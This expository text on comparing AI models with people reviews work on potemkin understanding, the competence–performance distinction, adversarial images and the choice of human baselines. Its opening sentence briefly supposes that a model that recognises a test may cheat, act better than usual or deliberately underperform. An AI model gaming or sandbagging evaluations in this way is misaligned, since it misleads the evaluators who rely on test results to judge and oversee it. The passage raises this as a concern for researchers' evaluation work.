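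Recognising a test does not always inflate a model's score. The model might behave better than usual, look for a way to cheat, or deliberately do badly. A model can also take a shortcut without being aware of the test, and a language model's wrong answer can still come from a simple preference for one cue. But researchers can no longer assume that a model is unaware of the test just because it is a network.

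### When an exam is informative

Passing a good exam probably means that a student understands most of the subject, but it may not mean the same for a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that what a mark shows depends on how the test-taker is likely to misunderstand the subject. An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but it works for people because they tend to make a limited range of mistakes, and examiners choose questions that expose them.

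Suppose people hold only three ideas of what a haiku is. Some correctly think its lines have five, seven and five syllables, some think they have five, eight and five, and others accept any poem with three lines. An examiner can then identify those who understand by showing everyone a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables, because only those who understand will reject it. But a machine might follow the correct rule except for poems about frogs, in which case it would pass this test despite being wrong about haiku.

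Mancoridis and colleagues put the argument in formal terms. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to each example or statement x that it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller part of S would be enough. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly impressive façades with nothing behind them.

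The paper claims that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This condition is stronger than the argument requires. A model could misunderstand a concept in ways people don't, and the exam would still be valid if those misunderstandings also led to wrong answers on it. The exam is invalid only if a model could misunderstand the concept and still pass.

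To look for misunderstandings that a correct definition can hide, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They chose definitions as the first test because a person who can define a concept correctly is assumed to understand it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined. The first of the published "potemkin rates" needs to be read with care because it is scaled so that random guessing gives 1.

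| Task after a correct definition | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

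Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge examples the models had written themselves. GPT-4o's incoherence score was 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini's score was 0.03. In another test, models answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote related questions, answered those, and then marked the answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning the marks differed from the expected marks about 31% of the time. The researchers call this rate a lower bound, since a model might also accept its own wrong answers.

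For example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when marking it. This inconsistency shows that the model made a mistake somewhere, but not that it has a stable misunderstanding of cousins. The two measures also rank models very differently. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, but its potemkin rate on the automatic test was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

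The main weakness of the study is its human comparison. The argument is about how people misunderstand concepts, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a matched group of people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make these errors. Yet people can also give a correct definition without understanding the concept. For example, some physics students can recite Newton's third law but get the question about the truck and the car wrong.

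Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one definition may be too little evidence of understanding, and they tried adding questions about how to use the concept. Models that also answered these correctly did only modestly better on further questions. But as the paper describes the measure, a model had to answer ten further questions to count as understanding the concept. If all ten answers had to be right, someone who was right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time.

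The results are good evidence that these seven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could define more concepts than they could reliably use. They don't show that people don't have the same gap, or that every exam written for people is useless for testing models. An exam that asks students to apply a concept in many ways is harder to pass without understanding the concept than one that asks only for a definition.

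### Unequal test conditions

The definition of potemkin understanding treats any wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation. By this standard, a poet who miscounts one syllable doesn't understand haiku. Psychologists avoid this conclusion by distinguishing competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion.

Firestone applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. They seem to expect things to fall, so they may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well. A network's strange error may likewise reflect the conditions of the test.

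Adversarial images can make networks and people seem more different than they are, because the two receive different input. These images contain small changes that cause a network to give the wrong answer, and people often can't see the changes. But a network receives every pixel value exactly, while a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to make the cat look more like a dog, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

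Researchers can also give people a machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance. The label was just the best option available, so choosing it doesn't mean that people or networks identified the pattern as a crossword.

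A fair comparison sometimes requires different materials for people and networks. Ullman and colleagues found that people could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy dropped suddenly when the patch became slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks declined gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

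Firestone considers this similarity more important than the difference in the patches that people and networks needed. For research on shortcuts, that difference matters at least as much, because it suggests that people and networks relied on different features. A comparison that focuses on the similarity can hide this, even if it is fair for other questions.

Firestone's argument doesn't explain every failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they were close to chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find very easy. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the limits of human eyesight couldn't have caused the difference, because people did better. The gap is therefore hard to blame on the test for these nine networks,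 though other kinds of network may not share the difficulty.

The distinction between competence and performance would be useless if anyone could explain away a failure by claiming that the machine knew the answer. When a test condition may have caused the failure, Firestone asks researchers to change it and test again, or to argue that it can't explain the result. Results on the ConceptARC puzzles provide evidence for the distinction, because models sometimes stated the right rule but misread the picture.

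### Comparing machines with an idealised person

A comparison between people and networks can be unfair if researchers imagine how a person would behave and never test it. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging other animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

People can't always explain their own answers, which critics overlook when they object that nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers ask people to choose between options and then secretly hand them the one they rejected. Most people justify this "choice", often without noticing the switch, but the reasons they give can't have caused it because they actually chose the other option.

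Buckner also questions whether a network is always wrong when it uses a feature that people don't. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary pictures, so the features that seemed meaningless to people did carry information about what was in the pictures. Such a feature may still be a shortcut, but the fact that people can't see it isn't enough to show that it is.

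Finding the same fault in people and networks doesn't show that it has the same cause in both. For example, people who invent reasons for their choices and networks that are hard to interpret are both opaque, but perhaps in different ways. Buckner accepts this. He is trying to rebut certain arguments that networks are unlike people, not to prove that they are alike.

### Which people count

Whether a model has reached "human level" depends on which people took the test. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Paid online workers who said they were experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students got 80.8%, although they were not native speakers. A model that scored 75% would therefore do better than the online workers but worse than the students.

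The online workers may have misunderstood what counted as expertise on the recruitment site, or may have been inattentive. Other researchers recruit participants more carefully, but they choose very different groups.

| Study | People in the comparison |
|---|---|
| *GAIN* | Online workers aged 23 or older with work experience, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios, with checks for attention |
| *SciPredict* (2026) | Scientists who predicted experimental results in their own field, 74.4% of them with doctorates |
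| *TasteVal* (2026) | The best attempt by at least two experienced researchers on each task |

Each group may suit its study's question, but "better than people" means something different in each case. The *TasteVal* comparison is especially demanding. If a model is exactly as good as two experts and luck determines whose attempt turns out best, the model will beat both only a third of the time, so someone could wrongly conclude that it is worse than an expert.

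Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people. For research on surface features, this includes considering what the people already know. Comparing a model with physics professors can show whether it sorts problems as experts do, but not how a beginner would learn to sort them. Online workers may be beginners at physics, but they have a lifetime of experience with shapes and colours.

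An average can also fail to describe any individual in the group. When shape and colour were both easy to see and equally reliable, Malhotra and colleagues' participants split almost evenly between those who relied on shape and those who relied on colour. A network that gave the two features equal weight would be close to the participants' average, but almost none of them learned the task that way.
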